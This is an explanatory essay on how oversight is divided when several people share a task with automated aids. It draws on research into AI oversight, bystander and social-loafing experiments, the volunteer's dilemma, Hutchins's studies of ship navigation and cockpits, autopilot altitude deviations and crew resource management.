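# Who is actually overseeing when humans and AI share control of a task

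## What it means to oversee a shared task, and what a second overseer should add

Human oversight of a task means that people watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Often a machine does part of the task or advises on it, and more than one person has the job of watching. Ships' bridges, airliner cockpits, breast-screening clinics and companies that run AI agents all work this way. Two watchers should catch more errors than one, but each may leave the watching to the other or to the machine.

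A car journey shows the problem. A woman is driving through a town with her brother beside her, following a navigation app. The app directs her left into a street that the council made one-way last month. She half notices the no-entry sign at the corner, but she drives up the street the wrong way because the app has been right all morning and she assumes her brother would have said something. He is reading his messages, since she is driving and the app is giving directions. The company behind the map counts on drivers to read signs.

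Suppose a driver misses a road sign that her passenger could also have seen. She had a duty to look for it, but he would have had one only if she had asked him to help. Only she could steer, though he could have shouted a warning. Any task that people share with a machine raises the same questions: who could see the error, whose duty it was to look, and who could act on what they saw. The answers are often different people.

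In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work out what human oversight of AI should mean. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

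The word "deliberate" is important for shared tasks because, on this view, oversight requires somebody to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. An overseer is a person charged with noticing and correcting errors in a task, whether or not they also do part of it. The driver was an overseer, but the brother was not, because nobody had assigned him the role, even though he might have noticed an error. An automated agent is a machine that does part of a task or advises on it, such as a navigation app, an airliner's autothrottle (which sets engine power) or an AI model.

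### Noticing, acting and answering

Talk of who was "responsible" for an error tends to run together noticing it, having the authority to act, and being answerable afterwards.

Gaube and colleagues say that noticing requires the relevant information to reach the overseer, who must then detect it and interpret it correctly. A van may hide the no-entry sign from the driver, she may be looking elsewhere, or she may mistake it for a sign about lorries. A second person watching helps if the driver is looking elsewhere, but much less if the van blocks the view of both.

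An overseer who notices a problem must also be able to intervene. That takes permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, as well as coordination when several people share the oversight. The intervention must also be available at that moment and have consequences the overseer can accept. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these conditions, an organisation can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent, creating an illusion of control.

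Answerability comes later and follows different rules. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) treat it as a duty to give reasons to people entitled to ask for them. Blame follows only if the person can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Their example is a research leader who lets an AI agent run her correspondence. If the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, she still owes an explanation, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. So a person can be answerable for an error that she did not notice and could not have stopped.

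They also reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with less for each person as more people share it. In their view, the research leader and the company that supplied the agent can both be fully answerable for the same harm. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single overseer, because their analysis of responsibility is hard to extend to several people who share the job. It therefore leaves out two people keeping watch together, the case where the idea of divided responsibility is hardest to dispel. Whatever the ethics, people in groups often feel and act as though they were only partly responsible.

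A worked example in Gaube and colleagues shows how parts of oversight can be divided among different people. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 per cent fit. A hiring manager looks at applicants one by one and may ignore a score. A technician watches figures for whole groups of applicants and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness. When the researchers wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers. Suppose the system transcribes applicants with strong accents badly. The manager sees one puzzlingly low score and can assume that the technician would have caught a general fault, while the technician sees a small shift in an average and can assume that the manager is checking individuals.

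People who rely on an automated agent typically make two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the agent did not point it out. A commission error is following the agent's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. The wrong turn was a commission error, because the driver could have read the sign. It would have been an omission error if the app normally chimed when the speed limit changed but stayed silent at some new roadworks, and the driver kept to the old speed past a clearly posted limit. Both errors stem from automation bias, the use of an automated agent's output as a substitute for looking and checking.

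Automation bias is narrower than trust. A driver who follows a good navigation app but still checks the road signs trusts the app without showing automation bias. A driver whom the app misleads on a street with no signs has not made a commission error, because nothing there contradicted the advice. Two overseers who both rely on the same output will tend to be wrong at the same time.

### What a second check is worth on paper

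Engineers use redundancy, giving more than one person or device the same checking job, so that one can catch what another misses. The arithmetic is short. If a checker catches a share p of errors, the share that gets past is 1 − p. If the checks are independent, so that one checker's miss does not make another's more likely, the share that gets past n of them is (1 − p)^n, and together they catch

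1 − (1 − p)^n.

One checker with a catch rate of 0.8 lets through 20 errors in a hundred. If checkers miss errors independently, two let through 4, a combined catch rate of 0.96, and three let through fewer than 1.

That is an attractive return on one extra salary, and it depends on independence, which is hard to come by. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that one checker misses, and r for the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss is then

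q² + r·q(1 − q).

If two checkers each miss an error with probability q, and their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is q² + rq(1 − q). The first term is the probability that both would miss it if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which a common cause adds. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, three times the figure for independent checks. The second checker lowers the probability of a miss from q to this sum, a reduction of q(1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 0.2, that means 16 extra catches per hundred errors when r is 0, 8 when r is 0.5, and none when r is 1.

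Shared training, a shared screen or shared advice from one machine can all push r up, and so can the nature of the errors. If everyone can spot 80 of every 100 errors and no one can spot the other 20, each checker will score 0.8, and the second will catch nothing the first missed, even if the two have had no contact.

The formula for independent checks also assumes that either checker can get an error corrected. Suppose instead that each independently catches 80 per cent of errors, but the second has no authority and the first acts on only half of the second's warnings. The pair then corrects 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88 of the errors, the same share as if both had full authority and a correlation of 0.5. Giving either checker the power to stop the task also increases the number of false alarms. If each wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound cases, two independent checkers will together stop nearly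 10 per cent.

A further assumption is that people check as carefully in company as they do alone. Suppose they don't, and each of two independent checkers catches a share p′. The pair beats one person who catches 0.8 alone only if (1 − p′)² is below 0.2, so p′ must be above about 0.553. Each checker can therefore lose up to 31 per cent of their solo performance before the pair does worse than one person working alone. If the two checkers' results have a correlation of 0.5, each must stay above about 0.69, a loss of only 13 per cent.

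### Less effort in company

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes an old study by Ringelmann in which workers pulling a rope alone averaged 63 kg, while eight pulling together managed 248 kg, about half the total of eight solo pulls. Some of that shortfall is bad timing, because people in a team pull at slightly different moments. In 1974, Ingham and colleagues separated bad timing from reduced effort by blindfolding people who were pulling alone and letting them believe that others were on the rope. These people gave 90 per cent of their solo effort when they believed they had one partner and 85 per cent when they believed they had two to six.

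Latané and colleagues had students clap and shout as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. Output per person fell to 71 per cent of solo capacity in pairs, 51 per cent in fours and 40 per cent in sixes. These figures again reflect both low effort and poor coordination, since sound waves from several mouths partly cancel. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the students blindfolds and headphones so that each could shout alone while believing that others were shouting too, and effort still fell.

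Rope-pulling and shouting experiments can't establish a catch rate for checkers, but their results give a sense of scale. If having a partner reduced each checker's performance by a tenth, as it did in rope-pulling, two independent checkers would go from catching 0.8 each to 0.72 each and would still catch 0.92 between them. If the loss were as large as it was for pairs of shouters, they would catch 0.81 between them, barely more than one checker working alone.

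In rope pulling, every lost kilogram of pull is lost to the team, whereas a lazy checker does no harm when the partner catches the error. The lazy checker may know this. A second checker whose competent colleague has already corrected the work sees only the 20 errors in a hundred that the colleague missed, spread thinly through mostly sound work, and can reasonably suspect that the effort is wasted. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching text, gives that suspicion as a cause of loafing, since people ease off when they think their contribution is less noticeable or less necessary. Loafing also depends on whether anyone can identify individual contributions, and in many double checks nobody can tell afterwards who looked properly. Experiments on repeated checks, and on crews with automated aids, measure the effect in work that is more like oversight.

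### Hearing a call for help while others listen

Loafing affects how hard people look, while diffusion of responsibility makes each person who notices something feel less obliged to act because others could.

The best-known demonstration is Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). A New York University student sat alone in a small room to discuss the personal problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The experimenter had promised not to listen in. The other voices were recordings, and one of them mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he grew louder and less coherent, begged for help, choked and fell silent after about two minutes. Because only one microphone was live at a time, the real student could not talk to the others or find out what they were doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave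 the room and report the emergency, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

They varied how many people the student believed were listening. Of the students who thought only they could hear the seizure, 85 per cent reported it before the voice cut off. The figure was 62 per cent for those who believed one other person was listening, and 31 per cent for those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed there were four others.

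Darley and Latané suggest that the pressure to act and any later blame spread over everyone present, and that a person who cannot see the others may suppose one of them is already dealing with it. Indifference explains little, since students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They still seemed undecided when the experiment ended. Students in the larger groups also said that the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, though they had responded less often than students in smaller groups. So an overseer's assurance that a colleague's presence changes nothing is weak evidence.

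The victim cares whether anybody comes, which is a different question from the psychologist's. Darley and Latané calculate the chance of that in a footnote, using the redundancy formula with P as the chance that a single person helps when that person believes there are n listeners. Their percentages for the end of the seizure give 0.85 for one listener, 0.86 for two and 0.84 for five. If five people had each helped at the solo rate, help would have been practically certain. Diffusion of responsibility cancelled the whole benefit of the four extra listeners and also delayed help. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped in about half the cases, while the calculated chance of help with five listeners was zero.

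The samples are small, with 13 students in each of the smallest and largest conditions, so the three figures are nearly equal partly by luck. The fall in individual helping is much better established. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* reports a 1981 review in which people helped more when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent of lone bystanders helped, compared with less than 53 per cent of those in groups. The paper also cautions that the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which prompted the research, may not have had the dozens of passive witnesses that newspapers described. It adds that the presence of others does not always inhibit people. In one later study, women said they were more willing to step in when the other bystanders were women.

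### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models the situation as a game in which rational players let each other down, so none of this requires anyone to be confused or weak-willed. Each of N people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Acting costs c, which is less than b, and nobody knows what the others will do. A person alone would always act, since b − c is greater than zero.

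Now let each of N people decline with the same probability x. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who declines gets b unless all the N − 1 others decline too, which is worth b(1 − x^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, or everybody would switch to the better one. Setting them equal gives x^(N−1) = c/b, so each person declines with probability

x = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)),

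and nobody acts with probability

x^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Take a cost one fifth as large as the benefit:

| People who could act | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts if each kept acting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.089 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.134 | 0.0003 |

Oddly, failure becomes more likely as the group grows. People stay undecided only if the chance that all the others decline equals c/b, here 0.2, whatever the size of the group. The chance that nobody acts is that 0.2 multiplied by one's own chance of declining. Since one's own chance of declining rises with every extra person, the chance that nobody acts rises too, approaching 0.2 in a very large group.

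The game also has equilibria in which one particular person acts and the rest do not. The job then always gets done, and only one person has to make the effort. The players need some way to settle who that person will be, and Diekmann concludes that the game has a definitive rational solution only when they can talk freely. A duty roster would serve the same purpose. Probably the most useful lesson for anyone organizing a watch is that the trouble comes from the lack of an assigned person rather than the number of people.

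The model is half right about what people do without a roster. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all, the opposite of the prediction. They could account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices, since even a large group needs only one person who acts against the calculation.

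Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much bigger groups, with 648 participants who played once for real money. The benefit was 10 euros and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 67 per cent of groups of three had a volunteer, close to the 65 per cent the equilibrium formula predicts. At the higher cost, 41 per cent did. For groups of 15, the formula predicts 52 per cent at the lower cost and 21 per cent at the higher, but all twelve such groups had a volunteer, as did the four groups of 39 or more. At the lower cost, a fifth of the people in the groups of 15 volunteered, about three per group when one would have been enough.

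Research on public conflicts points the same way. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from mild arguments to serious violence. Coders counted a bystander as helping if they made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, consoled a victim or gave practical aid. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, but at least one person helped in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

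The 90.9 per cent is high compared with earlier estimates, including one of 10.8 per cent from official files on assaults. A broad definition of helping may explain some of the gap, although the footage had no sound, so it missed anyone who only shouted. The finding is also a correlation, and fights that draw a crowd may differ from fights that do not. It does not refute Darley and Latané, because Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each individual was less willing to help in a larger crowd. Individual willingness can fall as the crowd grows while the chance that somebody acts still rises, as long as willingness falls slowly enough.

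Whether it falls slowly enough on a bridge or in a control room is a separate question. People around a street fight can all see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. The students on the intercom could hear the emergency but not one another. Two overseers on a watch can usually talk to each other, so their situation is more like the street fight, but the error they are there to catch may not be noticeable until one of them looks for it.

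## Navigation teams on Navy ships and the airliner cockpit

People on a ship's bridge can hear one another and watch much of one another's work. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins spent years observing such teams, first on Navy ships and then in airliners. His studies helped found distributed cognition, the study of how people in a group use their tools to remember, calculate and catch errors together.

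In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) define a mental task to include everything that takes part in it. People may divide the task among themselves, leave part of it to objects, or prepare in advance what they will need. For example, a family with a shopping list on the fridge will buy milk even if nobody remembers that they need it, so their memories alone don't explain how they managed it. On this view, whether anyone catches an error depends on the arrangement of people and instruments as well as on how careful each person is.

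### Three bearings where two would do

Hutchins boarded a Navy ship in November 1980 to study its engine crew, but a day on the navigation bridge led to his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) summarises how the book's navigation team, up to ten people on a helicopter transport ship, tracks the ship's position in San Diego harbour.

The team usually repeats the job every three minutes. Two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship. At a signal, they together sight three landmarks through devices with a compass scale, which gives each landmark's bearing, or compass direction. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in the log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then draws them as lines on the chart. Others measure the water's depth and take radar readings. The navigator and an assistant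 supervise, but no one is ever aware of everything that is going on.

One bearing places the ship somewhere on a line through the landmark. A second bearing gives another line, and the ship's position is plotted where the two cross. But the lines would cross even if one bearing were wrong, and the plotter would have no warning. Three lines form a small triangle, because no sighting is perfect, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger. If a bearing taker misreads the scale by three degrees for a landmark two nautical miles away, the line on the chart misses the ship's true position by nearly 200 metres.

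The size of the triangle doesn't show which line is wrong. It can also mislead, because all three bearings depend on the same compass. A compass that is a few degrees off usually enlarges the triangle too, but if the ship lies on the circle that runs through all three landmarks, the lines still meet at one point, in the wrong place. A separate source of information helps. In a forum thread on *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner who saw Navy bridges at work from 1972 to 1987 recalls a second team that plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a back-up in poor visibility. A bearing taker's mistake would not affect that team's plot.

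### Four conditions for catching an error

Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, watched navigation teams on several ships during real operations and made sound or video recordings on three of them. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but its members made surprisingly many errors. The teams noticed and corrected virtually all of these, so the finished positions didn't show how many there had been. Seifert and Hutchins argue that some error is unavoidable in such teams because experienced people keep leaving and novices learn the job by doing it.

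In their account, catching an error requires access to it, knowledge of what should have happened, spare attention and a suitable perspective.

Access means seeing or hearing the error, or some sign of it. A recorder who repeats a bearing aloud gives everyone in earshot a chance to question it. A bearing taker works alone at the side of the ship, so nobody is beside him to notice if he sights the wrong tower. Letting people observe more of each other's work helps them catch errors but also distracts them.

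Anyone looking at the chart could see the mark a novice had made, but recognising that it was wrong took knowledge of the method. He had to work out how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already due west of the harbour entrance. He measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked off that distance from the entrance. A more experienced quartermaster, a sailor who specialises in navigation, saw that going as far as the mark would make them late. Suppose the ship was 10 nautical miles out and making 10 knots. It would reach the mark, 40 miles out, at 1500 and get home at 1900. The novice should have set aside the hour needed to return from the present position and split the other three equally between going out and coming back, which meant turning back at 1330.

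People under a heavy workload tend to make more errors and have less time to watch each other. The plotter's job offers some protection, because he cannot finish the fix without seeing how large the triangle is.

Perspective is how a person thinks of the information. A bearing taker may think of a bearing as just three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn it back into a direction and may see that the line runs nowhere near the ship. Seifert and Hutchins consider giving bearing takers a picture of the full compass circle so they would notice implausible readings themselves. But people who know roughly what to expect may read what they expect. Though the bearing taker and plotter might each catch more errors, they would also become more likely to miss the same ones.

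Team members gain much of the knowledge they need to catch errors by working their way up. Novices start with the simple jobs of gathering data and move on to the harder ones of processing it, the same path the data takes through the team. So whoever receives a bad bearing has probably taken bearings before and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins see no sign that anyone planned this arrangement. But the bearing takers may never have plotted, so fewer people are qualified to catch a senior member's error.

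Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others do the computing but does none of it. The evaluator can check whether the position on the chart fits what is outside the window, which nobody else would reliably do. But this leaves one fewer skilled person to do the work, which may mean the team makes more errors. The evaluator may also notice an error much later than someone doing the computing would. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify this trade-off.

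They also report that, unlike people in the loafing experiments, each member seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process he could contribute to, as well as for his own job. One plausible reason is that each person had his own task, and his colleagues could usually tell whose number was wrong. However, the team could only correct errors in the position plotted on the chart. The conning officer, who directs the ship's movements, decided what to do with that position.

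### One landing speed in an MD-80

An airliner's cockpit has fewer people and more instruments. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how two pilots prepare to land an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. The pilot flying controls the aircraft. The pilot monitoring, called the pilot not flying in older texts, watches the flight, calls out deviations, runs the checklists and talks to air traffic control. Both are overseers because each must notice errors, but the pilot monitoring has more time to look for them.

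An airliner must land slowly enough to stop on the runway but fast enough not to stall, or lose the lift that keeps it in the air. The right speed depends on the aircraft's weight, which it computes continuously. In the example, the instrument panel shows 121,600 pounds. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is light, the pilot monitoring opens a booklet of speed cards to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card lists a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed, set to 40 degrees.

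The pilot monitoring puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them back. Each pilot also sets small markers, called speed bugs, at those speeds around the rim of their own airspeed dial, so neither has to remember a number such as 128.

On the final approach, the pilot monitoring reads out the checklist item for the speed markers. Each pilot compares their own dial with the other's and with the card, then confirms aloud that the markers are "set and cross-checked". At 500 feet, the pilot monitoring calls out the height, the difference between the actual and target speeds, and the rate of descent. Once the flaps are in their landing position, the pilot monitoring also calls out the speed whenever it strays more than 5 knots from the target. An orange marker for the target speed is about 10 knots wide, so the speed is close enough if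 the needle points at any part of it. The pilot flying needs these callouts to correct the speed because they are too busy with the approach to keep looking at the dial.

Hutchins calls this system surprisingly redundant. The same speed is written on the card, spoken by the pilots, shown on two dials and perhaps remembered by both pilots. But most of these are copied from the card, so checking them against it can reveal only copying errors.

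| What the pilots compare | Error they can catch | Error they cannot catch this way |
|---|---|---|
| The weight printed on the card with the weight display | The wrong card | A wrong weight on the display |
| The numbers read aloud with the numbers repeated back | A misheard number | The wrong card |
| The markers on both dials with each other and with the card | A marker in the wrong place | The wrong card |
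| The airspeed needle with the orange target marker | Flying too fast or too slowly | A wrong target speed |

Suppose the pilot monitoring opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds by mistake. The safe speed rises with the square root of the weight, so the card will show a landing speed of roughly 123 knots instead of 128. Both pilots set their markers to 123 and see that the dials match each other and the card. If they also use 123 as their target, the pilot monitoring will report at 500 feet that the aircraft is exactly on speed. The speed itself gets a real second check only if someone looks back at the weight display, a few inches above the card, or remembers that an aircraft this heavy normally lands faster.

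Copies are still useful because pilots do make copying errors. Hutchins thinks swapping digits is probably the most common mistake in reading the card, and comparing the dials would catch it.

### Watching without a comparison group

Both studies explain how a team can catch errors, but neither measures how many more it catches than one person would. Seifert and Hutchins observed people navigating both alone and in teams but give no error counts to compare the two. Their "virtually all" covers only the errors that the observers recognised. Because every team performed satisfactorily, they also could not check whether a failing team lacked one of the four conditions.

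Hutchins held a commercial pilot's certificate and had observed more than 100 airline flights. He calls his description of the speeds "somewhat stylized" because he took the procedures from an airline's manual and left out extended examples of real crews, whose technical detail would have overwhelmed most readers. He never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, but a hundred flights without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, and crews may take more care with a researcher sitting behind them. Hutchins adds that crews do sometimes miss such items, occasionally with fatal results.

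Hollan and colleagues concede that observation alone sometimes leaves several explanations open, and recommend experiments to narrow them down. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* says that teams notice a wider range of cues and bring more kinds of expertise, but warns that they also have weaknesses. The four conditions are best read as a list of what to look for when a team misses something. Automated cockpits soon provided examples of teams missing problems.

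### When the autopilot changes something silently

Air traffic controllers separate aircraft largely by assigning them different altitudes, usually at least 1,000 feet apart. In *Altitude Deviations* (1993), Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues studied 100 reports from airline pilots whose aircraft had strayed from an assigned altitude. Half came from conventional cockpits and half from "glass" cockpits, which have electronic displays and a flight computer that can guide the aircraft along a programmed route.

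In one of the glass cockpits, the autopilot was taking the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, where it would level off automatically, while both pilots programmed a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits to land. The captain entered the wrong starting point, and the aircraft began an unexpected turn. The captain switched off the autopilot to stop the turn, which also cancelled the automatic levelling off. Neither pilot noticed, because the descent did not change at that moment. While they searched for the cause of the turn, the aircraft sank to about 14,500 feet. A warning horn sounded, but the captain mistook it for the routine alert that comes before reaching an altitude, and realised the error only when the first officer looked up and saw how low they were.

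Both pilots made the same omission error. They spotted the turn immediately because it was unexpected. The levelling off they expected did not happen, and Palmer and colleagues argue that people are much slower to notice the absence of an expected event, especially one expected some time later. All four conditions had weakened together, which hid the descent from both pilots for the same reasons. Little besides a small status display showed them the change, and they had to remember that switching off the autopilot had this side effect. Both were focused on the flight computer and trying to explain the turn.

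Ships have the same problem. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, concludes that bridge automation creates new kinds of error and means crews notice them later.

In another of the altitude reports, the captain did suspect an error. The controller had told the crew to cross a certain point at 13,000 feet, but the first officer entered 11,000 in the flight computer and later set the altitude window, which shows the target altitude, to match. The captain noticed that the aircraft was falling behind the required descent, saw 11,000 in the window and asked whether that was the clearance. The first officer said it was. The captain had checked the window against the first officer's memory, which contained the same mistake. A call to the controller would have settled the matter. The usual altitude at that point was 11,000 feet, which made the wrong answer easier to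 believe.

The pilots of 13 glass-cockpit aircraft and 8 conventional ones mentioned a missed cross-check. Those of 10 glass-cockpit aircraft and 6 conventional ones mentioned failing to monitor the autopilot. Problems programming the flight computer came up in 14 glass-cockpit cases and no conventional ones, while uncorrected mistakes in repeating a clearance back to the controller came up in 12 glass-cockpit cases and 21 conventional ones. We can't tell from these counts which kind of cockpit is safer, because pilots choose whether to file a report. One reason to file is that it gives them limited immunity from legal action.

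The reports suggest that people skip checks because, as Palmer and colleagues point out, doing so rarely has an obvious penalty. If the autopilot levels off correctly, the plane ends up at the same altitude whether or not the crew watched it.

One airline made the check harder to skip by having the pilot who sets a new altitude announce it and point to the altitude window until the other pilot reads the number aloud. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error under this procedure, compared with four under the standard one. Crews will not necessarily catch twice as many errors, since several of the eight comparisons may involve the same misheard number. A more certain benefit is that if the second pilot does not read the number aloud, the first knows that nobody has checked it.

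Cockpit design can remove such signals. In the old Boeing 727, a pilot could hear a wheel spinning whenever the other pilot adjusted the aircraft's trim, its balance in flight. Hutchins writes that captains in newer cockpits complained that they could not easily see what the first officer was entering in the flight computer.

Air traffic controllers provide a check from outside the cockpit. NASA ASRS's *Crossing-Restriction Altitude Deviations on SIDs and STARs* (1997) covers cases in which aircraft failed to cross a point at the required altitude. Crews detected 53 per cent of these errors and controllers 41 per cent. A controller may well notice what two pilots focused on the same computer have missed, but can only alert them, because the pilots are flying the aircraft.

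### Who answers when the cockpit forgets

Hutchins writes that speed bugs are part of how "the cockpit system remembers speeds", rather than aids to the pilots' own memory. This claim about how the work gets done implies that an investigator who asks only what the pilots forgot may overlook a poorly placed card or an easily missed status display. It does not imply that a cockpit can be answerable for an error, or that each pilot is only half answerable. The US aviation regulator can warn or fine pilots who stray from an assigned altitude, or suspend their licences, and the autopilot's part in the error does not transfer that liability to a machine.

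One pilot whose aircraft had descended 500 feet too low wrote to the reporting system: "My fault for assuming the first officer had it under control." The pilot also blamed the first officer for assuming that the autopilot had it, and the designers, managers and instructors for encouraging crews to use the autopilot as much as possible. All of them may deserve the blame, but the designers and managers could only have helped beforehand. During the descent, only the two pilots had both the duty to watch the altitude and the means to level the aircraft.

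## What the second pilot on an airliner catches

Airlines began training crews against that sort of assumption in the early 1980s, largely because of two accidents in the decade before.

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the light confirming that its nose wheel was down failed to come on. The crew set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet over the Everglades while they investigated. Three pilots and a company maintenance specialist became absorbed in the problem, which turned out to be a burnt-out bulb. Someone, probably the captain, nudged the control column, which released the altitude hold, and the aircraft began to descend. A chime sounded, but nobody reacted. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked only how things were coming along. The aircraft crashed into the swamp, and 101 people died.

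Six years later, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. This time the first officer and the flight engineer both noticed the problem and remarked on the dwindling fuel, but never forcefully enough to make the captain land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

In 1979 NASA held a workshop for the airlines, where its researchers argued that most of the crashes they had studied were caused more by poor leadership, communication and decisions than by poor flying. United started a full training course in 1981. Such courses, now called crew resource management (CRM), teach crews to share information, divide duties, cross-check and speak up.

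### What the training asks of a crew

Under CRM, the Eastern captain would have told one pilot to fly and watch the altitude before anyone touched the bulb. Much of the rest of CRM consists of set phrases. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a typical checklist, in which the pilot monitoring reads out an item such as "landing gear". The pilot flying checks it and answers "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked. The pilot monitoring then checks it too. Callouts also have set wording, such as "1,000 feet to go" when the aircraft nears its assigned altitude.

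Speaking up is harder to script, so many courses teach it in steps. One common version starts with a question, followed by an alert, a direct challenge and finally an emergency intervention. A first officer worried about fuel might ask how much the captain wants left at landing, then point out that the tanks will be empty in 15 minutes, then say that they must turn for the airport now. If the captain still does nothing, the first officer takes over. A junior pilot risks little by taking the early steps, and the later ones are direct enough that the captain is unlikely to take them as casual remarks.

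Salas and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM courses. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour in the intended direction, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying had become safer. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium one on knowledge. Accidents are too rare for one airline's record before and after a course to show much about its effect on safety, and aircraft and warning systems were improving over the same years. A pilot may also cross-check more diligently in front of an examiner than on a routine flight.

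### Sixty ordinary flights

Berman, an airline pilot himself, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 scheduled flights between 2005 and 2008. The flights came from three airlines, one of which supplied only two. He recorded every deviation he could see from the airline's written procedures, however small. Dismukes and Berman mostly don't call these deviations "errors", because some were sensible and others were hard to avoid.

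Dismukes and Berman counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists and 391 concerned monitoring. The other 314 concerned primary procedures, which are controlling the aircraft, navigating, communicating, planning and setting up the systems. Crews made between one and 38 deviations per flight. They had many opportunities to deviate, since one airline's checklists alone contained 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman put the rate at probably well below one per cent of those opportunities.

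They were more disturbed by how few deviations anybody corrected. Only 18 per cent were trapped, meaning that someone noticed and corrected them. The rate was over 35 per cent for deviations in primary procedures, 14 per cent for those in checklists and about 6 per cent for those in monitoring. Of the trapped deviations, 63 per cent were caught by the other pilot, 17 per cent by the pilot who had deviated, and 19 per cent by outsiders such as air traffic controllers. The other pilot therefore caught roughly 11 per cent of all the deviations Berman recorded.

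The rate varied enormously with the kind of deviation:

| Deviation | Times seen | Times trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| System or equipment set up wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Checklist used in place of the full sequence of actions it should follow | 48 | 1 |
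| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 |

A missing callout is harder to notice than a wrong setting, which stays on the panel for both pilots to see, or a wrong reply, which a controller can hear and call back about. People are slow to notice when an expected report doesn't come, as the altitude reports in the previous section showed. The pilot monitoring is usually responsible for the callout, and the pilot flying has little attention to spare for checking the other pilot's work. Pilots flying picked up fewer than one in ten of their colleagues' deviations.

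The call "1,000 feet to go" accounted for about two thirds of the late or missing callouts. Crews got it wrong about a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime that sounds at the same point. The call is meant to be a human check independent of the chime. If somebody has programmed the level-off wrongly, the chime may never sound, and a pilot waiting for it will not make the call. The two checks then fail together, and a second checker adds little when its failures are correlated with the first's.

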